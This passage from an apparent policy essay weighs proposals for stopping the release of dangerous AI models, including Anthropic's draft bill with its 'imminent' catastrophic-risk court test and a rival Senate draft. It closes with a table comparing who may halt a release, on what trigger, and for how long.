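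The outcome of the court test depends on the word "imminent". If officials showed that Heron could shut down a hospital network but knew of nobody planning to use it that way, a judge could reasonably find the risk catastrophic but not imminent, because an attack might be a year away or never happen. Heron would then launch. This would be a serious flaw for an open-weight model, because the weights would be on thousands of computers by the time an attack was imminent.

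Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic could fairly reply that the events of June showed why a court should be involved, since the Commerce Department did not have to show a judge its evidence before it acted against Fable 5. But that doesn't justify requiring that harm be imminent. A test of serious and likely harm would have given Anthropic the same hearing and the government a better chance of stopping a dangerous model. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because it was "not precise enough".

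In September, the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were drafting a rival bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Semafor described it as the only viable option before 2027. Cruz said it would address catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. If it covered only those threats, it would leave out hacking, the danger that prompted the American interventions in June.

The senators were close to an agreement when disputes with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a report by Punchbowl. Anthropic wanted developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power. Courts usually issue injunctions, but the senators had not published the text, so it is unclear whether the department would have had to keep applying to a judge or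 could have issued orders itself.

Anthropic's objection deserves some sympathy, because the department had already withdrawn the company's models once. But public disclosure can't replace a power to stop a release. A time limit on each order and a quick appeal would address the fear of abuse without removing the power.

A separate bipartisan draft from June would give CAISI, the department's testing unit, a statutory basis and $100 million a year, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Neither would let CAISI hold a model's release, but any of the schemes above would need a testing body of this kind.

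### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Default | Trigger for intervention | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | Developers supply safety evidence before release | Risk thresholds that the law would define | Government, accountable to Parliament | None in its summary |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | No high-risk system without approval; lighter rules for others | High risk of harm to human rights | A new regulator | Left to the bill |
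| Amodei | A wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | A large gain in capability, or risky training | Government | 60 to 90 days for the wait |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Launch | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | None reported |
| Senators' draft | Launch, as far as reports show | Catastrophic biological or nuclear risk, according to Cruz | Commerce Department, perhaps through a court | None reported |

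The table gives a number of days only for work inside a company, not for a release. Politicians and companies have argued at length about who should be able to stop a model and on what evidence, but much less about how long the stop should last. The American order against Fable 5 ran "until further notice", and a British bill based on any of these proposals could allow the same. Its drafters would have to take any deadlines from elsewhere, such as the 30 working days ministers have under the National Security and Investment Act to decide whether to call in a takeover.
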